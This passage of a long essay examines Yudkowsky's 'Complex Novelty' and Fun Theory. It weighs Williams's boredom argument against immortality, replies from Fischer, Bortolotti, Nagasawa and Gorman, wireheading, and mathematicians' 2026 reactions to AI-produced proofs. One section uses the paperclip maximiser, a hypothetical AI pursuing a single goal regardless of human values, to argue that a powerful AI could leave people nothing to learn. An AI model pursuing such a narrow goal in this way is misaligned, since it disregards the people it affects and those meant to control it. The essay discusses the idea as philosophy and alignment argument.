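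Williams sets two conditions for wanting to live forever. The person who lives on must really be me, and the life must be suitably related to the aims I have now in wanting to survive. He then presents a dilemma about the second condition. If EM's character stays the same, everything that could happen and make sense to a woman like her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If her character changes, it is unclear why her present self should care about a future full of projects she does not share, even if the future person is undoubtedly her.

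The dilemma depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as wanting food or painkillers, is one you have on the assumption that you will go on living. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel, gives you a reason to go on living. Williams thinks an immortal with a constant character would eventually run out of categorical desires.

In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of a 1994 essay, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2016) replies that Williams sets a much higher standard for immortal lives than for ordinary ones. Williams asks for something that would make boredom unthinkable at every moment, but people happily live ordinary lives that include long stretches of boredom. Fischer adds that an immortal wouldn't have to do one thing forever. He also separates self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones.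 Someone who climbs Mount Whitney to overcome a fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and have no wish to climb it again. But Fischer expects never to tire of Bach's second partita for solo violin, provided he doesn't listen to it all day. He also describes André, who found his favourite goose liver in a small Swiss town, stayed three more days and ordered it every evening.

Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), reply that Williams confuses two kinds of boredom. Situational boredom is a response to something in particular, such as a dull lecture, and it passes. Habitual boredom is a lasting lack of interest in life. Williams's argument requires immortals to suffer from habitual boredom, and Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue that he gives no good reason to think repetition would cause it.

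These replies are fairly convincing against Williams, but they help Yudkowsky less. Complex novelty consists of self-exhausting pleasures, such as discovering something for the first time. If repeatable pleasures are enough, Peer might be fine at his lathe. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin offer something closer to what Yudkowsky wants. They argue that life keeps producing new projects, since people keep writing new novels and new diseases keep appearing, whereas people who expect immortals to be bored picture a library with a fixed number of books. But they concede that this picture may fit fundamental truths, such as the laws of physics, which somebody might one day finish learning. In their paper, these truths are closest to Yudkowsky's deep insights. They reply that people would still enjoy applying these truths, which is reasonable, but that is a different kind of fun from discovering them.

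Gorman takes a position between Williams and his critics. A fifth viewing of *The Wizard of Oz* in a row may bore you only because you have temporarily stopped noticing what else is in it, but by the hundredth there may be nothing left in it that you care about. Gorman worries that life as a whole could become boring in this second way. There may be infinitely many possible projects, but each person could come to care about only some of them. Someone could listen to opera again and again, hoping to share a grandmother's passion for it, and still never come to like it. Some people might have a project that never ends, such as painting a better picture than any they have painted before. Nobody who has lived for only a few decades can know whether they have such a project, so Gorman thinks it would be irrational to be confident about either taking or refusing an elixir of immortality.

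This is a serious difficulty for the argument in *Complex Novelty*, which treats Fun Space as depending mainly on a mind's level. Two minds at the same level could have very different amounts of fun available, and a person might outgrow every problem that interests them while plenty remain that would interest someone else. A growing mind could also change its interests, but then it faces the other half of Williams's dilemma.

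### One more day at a time

Yudkowsky doesn't mention Williams in either post, but he accepts that the person will change. In *Continuous Improvement* he says he can't imagine a version of himself the size of a galaxy. He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, so he describes wanting to live forever as "just an induction on the positive integers". He is satisfied if his present self can see its own goals fulfilled, because a version of him a century older will be able to see another century ahead, and so on through thousands of later selves.

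This is a good answer to Williams's demand that the distant future serve the aims I have now. On Yudkowsky's view, my present aims only have to give me a reason to reach the next stage. Fischer makes a similar point about ordinary lives. Somebody who loves Manhattan for its excitement can foresee preferring warmth and quiet in old age without thinking it would be better to die first. Fischer thinks such a change is acceptable if it comes from the person reflecting on their experience at each stage, but not if somebody brainwashes them.

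But an induction also needs a reason why each step leads to the next, and Yudkowsky assumes that he will still want another day tomorrow. *Complex Novelty* makes this more plausible by arguing that there will be something new to do, but EM stopped wanting more days because she no longer cared. A long-lived person could partly test this step. No finite life could confirm that fun never ends, but if growing people regularly lost interest after three or four centuries, as EM did, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, and it would appear long before they ran short of atoms.

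Whether the distant self would still be the same person depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If it is memory, growth threatens identity much less than forgetting does, since a growing mind can keep its old memories and add to them. If it is physical continuity, a brain that expands slowly seems to preserve identity at least as well as a child's brain does when it grows into an adult's. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin read Williams as also requiring a stable set of categorical desires, which a growing mind might well lose, but they doubt that identity requires this. Williams also worried that anyone who spent eternity absorbed in intellectual inquiry would literally lose themselves in it. Fischer replies that a person who has stopped thinking about themselves is still the one having the experience.

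So gradual growth probably preserves the person at least as well as growing up does. But by the end of the 19,000 years, the original human brain would make up only one part in 10^54 of the mind. That mind might remember its first century perfectly but care about it roughly as much as an adult cares about one afternoon of childhood play.

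## What does the post imply for a good future after human-level AI?

A person could have endless new things to learn and still have a bad life. Near the end of *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky says that Peer "is doing more than one thing wrong" and that the post deals only with the lack of novelty. Other posts in Fun Theory cover the rest, and on 26 January 2009 he condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for anyone trying to imagine a future worth living in.

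Two of the laws come from *Complex Novelty*. One is that life should contain new experiences, preferably instructive ones, and that people who generalise quickly will need more of them. The other is that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence. *Complex Novelty* itself gave only the minimum speed.

Other laws require good challenges in place of drudgery, a world that engages the body and senses as well as the brain, and events with lasting consequences. A life spent on one brilliant but unconnected puzzle after another would have plenty of novelty but no lasting consequences. The laws are also in some tension. Yudkowsky advises people to alter their surroundings before they alter their minds, and to prefer small mental changes to big ones, yet *Complex Novelty* relies on minds that keep growing.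 Slow growth might satisfy both, but he leaves meeting every requirement at once "as an exercise to the reader".

Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had given three reasons for writing the series that includes *Complex Novelty*. First, people will not work toward a better future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. Second, anyone who argues that a good God would have made a better world ought to be able to describe one. Third, working out what makes a life worthwhile shows how little of it would survive in a galaxy run by a machine with randomly chosen goals. Yudkowsky complains that people who imagine a nonhuman future remove something like the taste for peanut butter but still fill it with minds that get bored with repetition. *Complex Novelty* mainly serves the first purpose. The third also requires that intelligence does not automatically come with boredom, which he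 argued about two weeks later.

### Which parts of life may repeat

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, published on 18 January 2009, sorts activities into levels, so that breathing doesn't count as boring just because it teaches nothing. The lowest levels include breathing and cell division, which have to repeat because they have so few variations, and which support everything more interesting. The highest include thinking and caring about other minds, which can stay the same forever because they leave room for an immense variety of particular thoughts and people. Yudkowsky illustrates boredom with the wrong thing by imagining a physicist who is happily discovering the laws of nature, gets bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decides to believe whatever she reads on the forum 4chan.

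Novelty belongs at intermediate levels of abstraction. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be boring, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

This gives Yudkowsky an answer to the commenter who thought a clever enough mind would see every problem as just another problem. He admits to a "small unreasonable fear" of the same kind. He pictures a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game until it can watch its own program and sees the same few routines running repeatedly. But he argues that solving problems is an activity of the highest kind, so a mind that can edit itself could reasonably choose never to be bored by it. He adds that he already knows in outline how learning works and still enjoys learning.

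But Yudkowsky doesn't say how to tell where the middle begins. A carpenter might regard carpentry as part of who she is, with room for endless variety underneath. One commenter suggested a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something they do only as a means to something else. That rule covers breathing and jumping in a Mario game, but it also implies that someone could carve table legs forever without getting bored, as long as other people needed tables.

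Yudkowsky thinks the desire for novelty is a terminal value. Evolution presumably gave humans boredom because it made them explore, but people now want new things for their own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. He includes boredom, sympathy and consciousness in a short list of human qualities, and thinks that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future.

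### The paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI need not get bored, even though every intelligent agent has to balance exploring new options against exploiting the best one it knows. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would put some resources into finding better methods and use the rest to make paperclips by the best method it knew. As the improvements got smaller, it would search less and manufacture more.

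The search could end very soon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 paperclips an hour and has a million hours left. Each hour it spends on research means about 1,000 fewer paperclips made. The first hour of research raises its output by one paperclip an hour, which adds nearly a million paperclips over the remaining time, and each further hour adds half as much as the one before. The tenth hour gains about 1,950 paperclips. The eleventh would gain only about 980, fewer than the machine could make in that hour, so it stops researching and spends the other 999,990 hours making paperclips in exactly the same way. With a trillion hours left, it would do thirty hours of research. If every hour of research added a full paperclip an hour, it would still stop, but only after about half its life.

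An infinite series of deep insights would not change this. The six-state Busy Beaver champion may be fascinating, but the machine has no reason to look for it unless finding it would lead to more paperclips.

Several LessWrong users have replied that boredom is more than an accident of human evolution. One noted that coastguards and fruit flies use the same kind of search pattern because it is mathematically optimal. Another said that spiders and sea urchins seem to tolerate extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans, which live longer and have more to learn, suffer from it. This user argued that as long as powerful minds compete, their world will keep changing, and only minds that keep learning will stay powerful. In the example above, competition would keep making the machine's old research obsolete, so an eleventh hour might well be worthwhile. This is a fair objection to the idea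 that a machine would soon stop exploring, but it doesn't apply to an AI with no rivals. Even competing machines would explore only as far as it was useful, and they might not enjoy it.

Yudkowsky returned to boredom eleven days later in *Value is Fragile*, where he argues that losing one human value could make the future worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, which replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it discovers anything, and an unconscious mind whose real discoveries nobody is there to enjoy. Complex novelty would be missing or worthless in each of these futures.

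The mind without boredom is a less convincing example than it first appears. If it had nearly all the other human values, it would presumably want to understand the world, keep its friends and raise children, and it could do none of that while replaying one experience. The example works only if this variety depends on boredom, or if the mind pursues one value so strongly that it neglects the rest. An AI might do that, but Yudkowsky's conclusion about novelty doesn't depend on it. The paperclip maximiser is enough to show that a powerful AI may leave people with nothing new to learn, unless its goals or the people controlling it prevent this.

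Writing the word "novelty" into an AI's goals would not be enough either. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who count a different shade of pixel as something new, and whose whole civilisation would look to humans like the same thing over and over. An AI could pass Ziesche and Yampolskiy's weak test for novelty with random digits. *Complex Novelty* does better by requiring that something new also teach a lesson. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a similar measure, which rewards a learning system for how much it improves at compressing what it has observed. Random digits earn no reward, because learning can't make them compressible.

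### People who are happy to repeat themselves

Robin Hanson, the economist who shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, was the first to comment on *In Praise of Boredom*. He asked whether the post described the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Hanson wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

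Yudkowsky replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same movie each time they go to the theater. He thought their lives looked repetitive only because Hanson was viewing them from a distance. But his examples show that people like variety, which is different from wanting to learn. Someone who eats curry on Monday and pizza on Tuesday may learn nothing from the change. Hanson could accept these examples and still doubt that most people want *complex* novelty.

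Another commenter contrasted people who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the latest Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. A defender of Yudkowsky suggested that the Mario Kart players notice finer details, and said he found something new each time he watched *King Kong*. A third reader answered that "novelty" may be the wrong word if it includes watching the same movie again. The commenter who raised the example also wondered whether it would be fair to give the Mario Kart players half of everything and let them enjoy themselves for longer, since growing minds will use more and more energy for their fun. This would be a real political problem, because a mind that insists on improving by 2% a year could use up the universe in thousands of years.

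A craftsman who perfects one skill is a better example for the critics than Hanson's winners. Yudkowsky says he could see himself carving one table leg if there was something non-obvious to learn from it. One commenter asked, "Not even four, so that you could then make a table?" and wanted more respect for the pleasure of doing things without an educational excuse. Another imagined a carver whose complete theory of table legs fails at leg 89,402 because something is crawling in the wood.

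The craftsman and Yudkowsky disagree only about the centuries after the craftsman stops improving, because until then each improvement is a lesson. Even for those centuries, Fun Theory as a whole supports his choice more than *Complex Novelty* does. In one of the 31 laws, Yudkowsky admires the hunter-gatherers who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, and asks what people in a good future could do for themselves. A carpenter whose friends eat at his tables has a reason to keep making them that Peer, with his warehouse full of table legs, does not have.

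### Getting rid of boredom instead

Some people would rather remove boredom from the mind than keep finding new things for it to do. The philosopher David Pearce is best known for his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) and for proposing to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. According to the EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he considers this technically feasible and ethically rational. In a 2025 text on his website, HedWeb, he includes boredom and disappointment among the experiences to eliminate. He thinks preventing experiences worse than neutral is all that matters ethically, but he also wants a future of "superhuman bliss".

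The best case for Pearce's proposal is that boredom hurts and that people may not need it. In his plan, differences between good and better feelings would guide people as pain does now. Somebody who never felt bored could still leave the lathe for group theory because they expected to enjoy it even more. This is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky wants, since he values a steady supply of novelty, not the unpleasant feeling that makes people look for it. The danger is an edit that removes boredom and also stops people from looking for novelty. One LessWrong user would welcome roughly that, and planned to ask a well-behaved AI to stop their brain from feeling bored, so that nobody would have to rearrange the universe to suit it.

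In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved all practical problems, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from the question of whether a life is interesting. Advanced neurotechnology could easily remove the feeling, so the harder question is whether anything in such a life would deserve interest. *Complex Novelty* depends on the same distinction without spelling it out, since Yudkowsky is horrified by Peer's life even though Peer is never bored.

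Some readers were not horrified even by the purest form of wireheading, which would produce what Yudkowsky calls "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. One commenter was more troubled by the prospect of spending eternity proving useless theorems, like Sisyphus with his boulder. Another saw no reason to avoid becoming orgasmium once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

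Yudkowsky answered an earlier suggestion of this kind by saying only that he wouldn't prefer to be a passive experiencer. In another exchange, a reader pointed out that people turned into orgasmium would never want it to stop, and somebody replied that people with jelly in place of a brain wouldn't object either. That is a good reason to ignore what a wirehead says about wireheading, but it doesn't show that wireheading is bad. GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory*, a wiki page on the series, explains that people can only choose values using the values they already have, which include love, learning and challenge as well as pleasure. This argument should persuade anyone who, on reflection, wants all of those things, but it gives someone who, on reflection, wants only pleasure no reason to change course.

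### If machines get there first

A commenter on *Complex Novelty* predicted that people would one day copy insights directly from one brain to another. An insight would then be fun only if it was new to everybody, because copying would take no effort, and learning the old way while pretending that copying didn't exist would be no true victory. The commenter doubted that nature contained enough problems for everyone and expected people to be left with artificial ones. Another reader similarly worried that if AI can achieve everything better than people can, people will have nothing left to achieve unless the machines set them challenges or go away.

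By Yudkowsky's definition, a lesson is new if *you* have not learned it, even if a machine already has. But he thinks the machine's knowledge can still do harm, and he concedes part of the objection in several of the 31 laws. He writes that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out doesn't always help them, and that offering people a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to those who refuse the offer. He also thinks human minds should not have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior ones, so he would either change people until they don't mind being unnecessary or keep the superior minds well away. He thinks we can probably build powerful AIs that are neither conscious nor meddlesome.

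Mathematicians met an early version of this problem in 2026. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy because a solution reliably came with new methods, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI can now produce the solution before anyone has done that work.

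On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers of AI-generated mathematics. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote afterward that they had made little progress on the main problems of the Langlands program, a huge web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) argued that even solving all of those problems would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that at that summer's international congress, even mathematicians who thought AI might surpass humans at every mathematical task rejected the idea that mathematics would then be finished.

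A childhood story from one Fields medallist who did not sign the declaration is even better evidence for Yudkowsky. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, starting with the case of cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, which are 7, 19, 37, 61 and so on. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24 and so on, and the next differences are always 6. He then found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row, and that the constant is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers failed to prove anything about Fermat's theorem, but he learned a lot. He was "blissfully ignorant" of Euler's proof, so the story doesn't show that he would have tried as hard if he had known about it.

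The declaration is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it seems. The signatories were defending a profession they love, not asking what would be fun after ten thousand years. They also feared that mass-produced results could "destroy fertile ground", which is closer to the commenter's worry than to Yudkowsky's optimism. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan asked why anyone should assume that AI will learn to prove theorems but not to explain them. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics communicator Grant Sanderson wants universities to reward explanations that show where an idea comes from, much as they have rewarded proofs. If AI becomes better than people at explaining too, his proposal will protect human careers only for a while.

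An explanation, though, threatens fun much less than a copied insight does. Someone who follows a good explanation doesn't make the discovery but still has to work to understand it. Copying the relevant brain circuits would remove that work too, so people who wanted to keep it would have to agree not to copy.

Artificial puzzles may also be better than the commenters feared. Bostrom points out that people can adopt goals that no machine can achieve for them, because the goal includes doing it themselves. If your goal is to play a round of golf, a robot can't achieve it for you by putting the ball in the hole. The Rubik's Cube is an artificial puzzle that other people had already solved, and it still taught Yudkowsky about parity.
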